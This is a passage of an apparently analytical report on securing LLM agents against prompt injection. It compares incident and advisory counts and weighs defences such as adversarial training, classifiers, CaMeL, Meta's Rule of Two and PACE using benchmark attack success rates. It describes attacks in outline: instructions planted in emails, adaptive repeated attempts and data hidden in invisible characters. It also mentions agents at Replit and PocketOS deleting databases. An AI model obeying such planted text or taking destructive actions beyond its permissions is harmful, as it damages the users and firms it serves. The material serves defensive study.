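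The voters and the incident records could both be right. Researchers demonstrated many of the best-known prompt injection flaws, such as EchoLeak, and reported them to the vendor before anyone was known to have been harmed. The records may also omit some real attacks, because an investigator can see that a file is gone but often can't tell which sentence in the model's context led to its deletion. But attackers may also have found easier methods, such as using a stolen password. The low count makes it doubtful that prompt injection causes most of today's harm, but it is only a weak reason to ignore the risk.

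Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is less disputed. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. That conclusion suits Zenity's business, but the cases at Replit and PocketOS also support it. Real Python links the rise to developers giving models more tools to act with.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last. It may have fallen because other risks grew, not because developers got better at checking output, and researchers were still finding unchecked output in Copilot in late 2026. Overlap between categories may also have contributed. In the 100 advisories, eight of the 12 output-handling cases were also cases of excessive agency, and someone who had to choose one category for such a case might well choose excessive agency.

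### Flaws that the three causes leave out

In the sample of 100 advisories, 36 or 37 have at least one of the three labels closest to missing guardrails and overexposed data: excessive agency, improper output handling and sensitive information disclosure. Better containment would have limited the harm in some of the others. But a good number come from other missing controls, so the three causes don't fit every advisory well.

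One of these is a check that a component is genuine. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes the same missing check in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let users install plugins, add-ons that give an agent extra abilities. A marketplace can have each plugin reviewed and pin the version that passed, which means recording an identifier for that exact version. The agents requested the pinned version but never confirmed that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's source code could therefore substitute different code, which would run without any action by the user.

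The repair is a short check in which the agent compares what it has installed with the pinned version and stops if they differ (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

This flaw comes from a missing integrity check when software is installed, and doesn't depend on anything a model reads or writes. Containment still affects how much damage it does, because plugins inherit the permissions of the employee who runs the agent. A plugin confined to one project folder could steal much less. AIR also argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, since the agent itself decides which code to install.

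AIR calls this the first supply chain vulnerability in AI agents. That claim is doubtful, because a planted instruction in Amazon Q reached users through an official release more than a year earlier. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. The finding is still striking because four companies with large security teams all left out the same simple check.

Poisoned data is another omission. An attacker may alter a model's training data, or the documents a tool later searches, so that the tool gives wrong answers or behaves badly. The missing control is usually a check on where the data came from. Limiting what the tool can read won't help if it needs the poisoned document. Shifat and colleagues found only seven such cases, and four of them also involved unsafe deserialisation.

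Some servers, such as the MCP server for looking up domain names, don't ask users to log in. The six supply chain cases with missing authentication are similar. Such a flaw counts as overexposed data if it lets strangers read something private, as with the open databases at DeepSeek and Moltbook. If it only lets them run a function, it is an ordinary access control failure in an AI product.

Runaway cost was as common in the sample as disclosure of sensitive information. A stranger might send requests that keep a model busy for hours and leave the owner with the bill, or that stop the service for everyone else. A spending limit or a quota would help, and either could reasonably count as an action guardrail. But many of these flaws have less to do with AI. In the full set of 295 advisories, 14 concern text-search patterns that become extremely slow on certain inputs, a problem that would need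 fixing in any program.

### What researchers choose to study

Academic papers cover a very different mix of flaws from the advisories. Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records from six databases and kept 85 papers on agent security, all from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 (66%) dealt with the perception layer, which includes prompt injection, jailbreaking and images altered to mislead a model. The brain layer was covered in 35 papers and the interaction layer in 24. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. The numbers add up to more than 85 because a paper can cover several layers.

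The 4.7% figure is probably too low. The review's table of vulnerability types cites nine different works under the action layer, which would be about 11% of the 85 if all nine are among them. Even 11% is a small share for the layer in which an agent deletes files or runs untrusted code.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience. A researcher can study prompt injection or jailbreaking by sending text to a commercial model and reading the replies. Studying a sandbox escape requires a working agent with realistic tools and a sandbox. Standard test sets for prompts also appeared earlier, which encouraged more research on prompt-based attacks. The review includes 47 papers on attacks and 12 on defences, but no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escapes.

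The review describes this pattern as misaligned with real-world risk, but it can't establish that by itself because it contains no data on harm. The advisories offer some support, since code and command injection are among the most common weaknesses they list. So does the LiLCVE dataset, in which nearly half of the flaws that involved a model ended in code execution. The comparison is rough, though, because many jailbreaking papers are about getting a model to produce forbidden content, which may matter a great deal without being a security flaw in any product.

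The review also stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out the sandbox failures of 2026. Most reports of those failures came from security companies, which can afford to build realistic tests and have products to sell.

### Flaws that never reach the records

All of these counts include only flaws that somebody found and published where the researchers looked. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub's database excludes flaws that were disclosed elsewhere or never reported. It contains mostly open-source packages, whose code anyone can inspect. Popular packages probably get inspected more, so a long list of advisories may reflect that attention as much as bad code.

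Flaws in hosted products are harder to count, because a company that repairs a service on its own servers often publishes no CVE. Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, but Cursor fixed its built-in browser without an advisory. Anthropic closed the report about Cowork's access to the Mac's files as "informative". Researchers made the Cursor and Cowork cases public, but a count based on advisories would miss both.

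Advisories probably undercount overexposed data more than any other cause. An advisory describes a fault in a product that many people use, whereas excess access is usually one organisation's mistake. No vendor will issue a CVE because a company shared its salary file with all staff, or because a developer left a powerful token in an unrelated file, as happened at PocketOS.

Incident records can include such cases, but they have a different bias. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and its owner may complain in public. A confidential figure that slips into a reply may be noticed only by the person who receives it, who has little reason to report it. OWASP's incident data may therefore overstate how common destructive actions are relative to such leaks.

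## Which fixes remove a cause, and which only make attacks harder?

Some fixes use ordinary software to enforce a limit, which holds even if the model follows every instruction an attacker gives it. Others only make the model less likely to follow those instructions. Specialists disagree about which kind deserves more effort, partly because they disagree about the root cause.

### The model, the design or plain neglect

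Developers have no defence against prompt injection equivalent to the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. Websites were slow to adopt those queries even when they were available. David C recalls that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. A similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build language models into most of their products without planning for prompt injection.

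Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the problem in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system that everything else relies on to behave correctly. Many processors can mark an area of memory so that the machine never runs its contents as code, and this protection is useful because it works every time. In an agent, the model becomes part of the trusted base even though it behaves correctly only with some probability. The researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

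Others blame the design of products that trust the model too much. Natanzi and Tang treat these vulnerabilities as failures of information flow, provenance (the record of where data came from), privilege and stored state across the whole application. One argument for this view is that people often want a model to follow instructions it finds in data. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a bug report, sees that the report depends on another and decides to summarise both. Agents also learn to use new tools from documentation that somebody else wrote. A model that ignored all such text would be much less useful, so developers have to decide whose text may change a task and by how much.

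Good evidence also suggests that the main problem is ordinary neglect. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real agents and matched each to a long-established security principle that the product had violated. At least four of the products gave the agent more privilege than it needed. The advisories on GitHub contained no new class of coding weakness, and PocketOS lost its database through a token with excessive permissions and badly placed backups. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, a distinction administrators understood long before agents existed.

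These positions are closer in practice than they sound. David C blames the model but recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning limits in ordinary software that don't depend on a model's judgement. Neglect is the best explanation where a known repair was easy, as with the MCP servers that pasted a value into a shell command. It explains less about an assistant that answers strangers' emails. Everybody agrees that such an assistant should have least privilege, meaning only the permissions its task requires. But nobody knows an agent's task until the user types it, whereas a phone app's developer can list the app's permissions in advance.

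### Defences that lower the odds

A probabilistic defence reduces the share of attacks that succeed, but can't guarantee that any given attack will fail. Training is one such defence. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful prompt injections. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this raised resistance to indirect prompt injection in the company's tests from 96.23%, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

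The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Rates also differ between models. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8.

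Small rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. Each one fails with probability 0.99, so the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. An attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success, up from about 18 at the earlier rate of 3.77%. That is a large improvement, but sending another email takes almost no money or effort. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100 firms using the same product also has about a 19% chance of succeeding at one or more of them.

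Real attempts are not fully independent. In the test of Opus 4.6's graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeating the attack in those achieved little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Adaptive testing, in which the tester revises the attack to suit the defence, has defeated many published defences and is becoming easier to automate. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

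Repeated attempts give the defender a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the early failures may reveal it. Logging works less well if each attempt targets a different company.

Classifiers and reviewing models provide another chance to stop an attack. Suppose the agent's model follows 1% of injections and a classifier misses 10% of those. Then 0.1% succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. This assumes the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which may not be true, since wording that resembles a legitimate request can mislead both.

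A classifier may also do badly on risks that its developers didn't anticipate. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, tested a guardrail called ShieldAgent on several sets of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. It scored 0.83 on one set and 0.18 on another, where 1 would mean it caught every unsafe case with no false alarms. The researchers were promoting a rival system, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

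### Six designs that limit a misled agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will work on the model. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

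| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
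| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Change the text or value that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any outside data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context after turning it into, say, a database query | If it is in the request, affect the query but not the wording of the reply |

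The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, an instruction in any file could make it send other documents to a stranger. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

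These patterns rule out some useful behaviour. An agent that answers questions from a database often checks the first results and runs another query if something is missing. The agent can't do that if the design keeps query results away from the model.

An agent whose plan is set in advance can still have too much freedom. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two seemingly harmless commands, search and move. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The plan doesn't limit which files the assistant can reach, so somebody has to restrict that separately.

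### How CaMeL tracks data

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-model and code patterns and adds labels to the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and gives a short program of the kind it runs. In the example, an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

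A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

To extract the address, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model that has no tools and must return only an email address. If a stranger has planted an instruction in the channel, the quarantined model may return the wrong address. But the privileged model has already written the program, so the instruction can't add a step to it.

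With the wrong address, Bob's message would still go to the stranger, so CaMeL also labels data. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the call and the labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy might block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source.

That policy would stop the stranger, but it would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address came from the same channel. The developer could instead have the program look up Bob's address in the company directory or ask the user to confirm it.

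Tracking data in this way can stop some attacks that sandboxes allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injection can still put sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes.

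Checking each call only as it happens can also waste work. Nikolaou and colleagues imagine a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team has approved it. CaMeL might let the agent complete a long investigation and then refuse the last step because the plan didn't include getting approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path through the plan before any tool runs and sends the planning model the problems to repair. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it may reject some safe plans.

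### Meta's Rule of Two

Few products run on an interpreter like CaMeL's, but almost any developer can apply a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

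This closely resembles Willison's three conditions, but it also covers planted instructions to delete or alter something. The properties can change during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal systems.

How well the rule works depends on how the developer removes a property. Taking away the mailbox credential works even if the model is completely misled. Human approval also satisfies the rule, but Meta concedes that a user might confirm a warning blindly.

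The rule offers little protection against an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only data from trusted authors. It complies because it has only two of the three properties, but it could still delete a database by accident, much as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did. Meta says the rule does not adequately address mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers still need least privilege.

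### Checking each action against the request

Some newer designs don't require the agent to fix its plan in advance. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. The system freezes the call's contents so that the agent can't change them during the check, then traces where they came from and lists the effects the call would have, such as sending a file to a particular address.

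PACE checks whether there is a path from untrusted text or protected data to an unsafe effect and, separately, whether the user's request authorised that effect. It determines this authority from the request alone, so nothing the model writes can extend it.

The strict version of PACE keeps every block that the path check imposes and checks the final form of each call. But Li and colleagues tested a more permissive version, which can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorised it, or repair a call without checking it again. Their strongest proofs therefore don't cover everything the tested version did. Their results show why they compromised. In one experiment, the path check alone cut the share of tasks an agent completed from 76.8% to 13.6%.

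### What protection costs in completed tasks

Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL and other defences on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks along with planted instructions. The table reports attack success for whichever group of attacks worked best.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: CaMeL | Attack success: PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: CaMeL | Tasks completed: PACE |
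|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

CaMeL reduced task completion by about 16 to 27 percentage points, while PACE reduced it by less than three. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL completed fewer than 4% of the tasks with any of the three models. This may be partly because a fixed plan works badly when each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one.

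These results are much worse for CaMeL than those summarized earlier in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which says it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, with newer models and as a competitor to their own system, so another team might get better results. A deterministic design can also let attacks through if its policies allow too much, so a benchmark score depends on the testers' policies as well as the design.

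PACE's small effect on task completion may not hold everywhere either. On a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks, it halved the completion rate, from 66.7% to 33.3%. It also let through 30.8% of the most effective attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna in a different benchmark, InjecAgent. An adaptive attacker succeeded on none of its 30 targets against PACE, compared with 21 when the agent had no defence. But with so few targets, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

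In AgentDojo tests without a defence, the most effective attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.6 Luna. TechRepublic reports that the same model failed on only 2.94% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI averaged over many attacks, whereas the table shows only the most successful group, and the agents and tasks also differed. A low failure rate in a system card is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in somebody else's product.

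### One fix for each cause in the bookkeeper's mailbox

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant starts with no protection, and the timber merchant's email misleads the model completely. The firm then adds one fix for each of the three causes.

For containment, the firm runs scripts in the same sandbox as before, so the merchant's script can't reach the accounts or the network. But the script can still produce a false total, which the assistant might repeat in its reply.

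To add the missing guardrail, the firm sets the assistant's plan before the model reads the email. The assistant may read this thread and write one reply, which goes only to the address in the firm's own list of suppliers. The email can't add a recipient or a second message. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that setting an email assistant's plan in advance doesn't protect the contents of its messages, so the reply could still accept the price rise.

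The bookkeeper might catch that if she had to approve the draft, but the action selector is a more certain solution. The firm writes a few standard replies, none of which agrees to a price, and the model can only choose among them. The worst a misled model could then do is send an unsuitable reply. The bookkeeper would have to write everything else herself, and might reasonably decide that the assistant isn't worth having.

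To limit the overexposed data, the firm gives the assistant a token that opens only the current thread, which keeps other merchants' prices out of its replies. The assistant can still repeat anything in the thread, including any private comment a colleague has added about how much the firm is willing to pay. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant can also hide data in invisible characters, so even a careful reader might approve a draft containing that comment. The harness could remove such characters before the draft is sent.

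The sandbox, the fixed recipient, the standard replies and the narrow token don't depend on the model resisting the email. Neither do older measures such as escaping and separate credentials for testing. A better-trained model would have resisted most emails like this one, but if it were the firm's only defence, a single failure would expose the whole mailbox. Classifiers and reviewing models have the same weakness, because they have to recognise the attack. An approval step can stop an attack even after the model has been fooled, but only if the bookkeeper notices what is wrong.

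### When the rules are wrong or too broad

Deterministic software enforces its rules even when they are wrong. If the firm's supplier list contains a fraudster's address, the harness will send replies there. If the bookkeeper gets tired of the narrow token and connects her whole mailbox, the sandbox will still contain the scripts, but the other merchants' prices could appear in a draft again.

Good rules for an agent are hard to write because they have to change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on a particular bug report saying that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that report and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the report, the agent needs different permissions, and it has already read text from strangers. Clearing its context would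 be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

PACE needs someone to write its rules too. A vague request such as "deal with my email" could authorise almost anything, or almost nothing, depending on how the developer translates it into permissions. The developer also has to describe every effect a tool can have, because the checks can't cover undeclared effects. The version Li and colleagues tested recognised some encoded copies of protected data, but not paraphrases or translations. They also prepared policies for each benchmark before the final tests, and a firm that bought such a system would have to write its own.

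Models can help write the rules, but that brings back some of the uncertainty the rules were meant to remove. CaMeLoT can use a model to translate a requirement from ordinary language into formal logic. Software then rejects any translation that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist, but a valid rule can still differ from what the user wanted. Yang, Liu and colleagues had models write guardrails as working code and found that, on average, over 20% of the first versions contained security vulnerabilities. An automated audit lowered this rate considerably. For guardrails that a DeepSeek model wrote for programming tasks, it fell from about 45% to 8%. Another model judged which guardrails were vulnerable, so these figures are uncertain.
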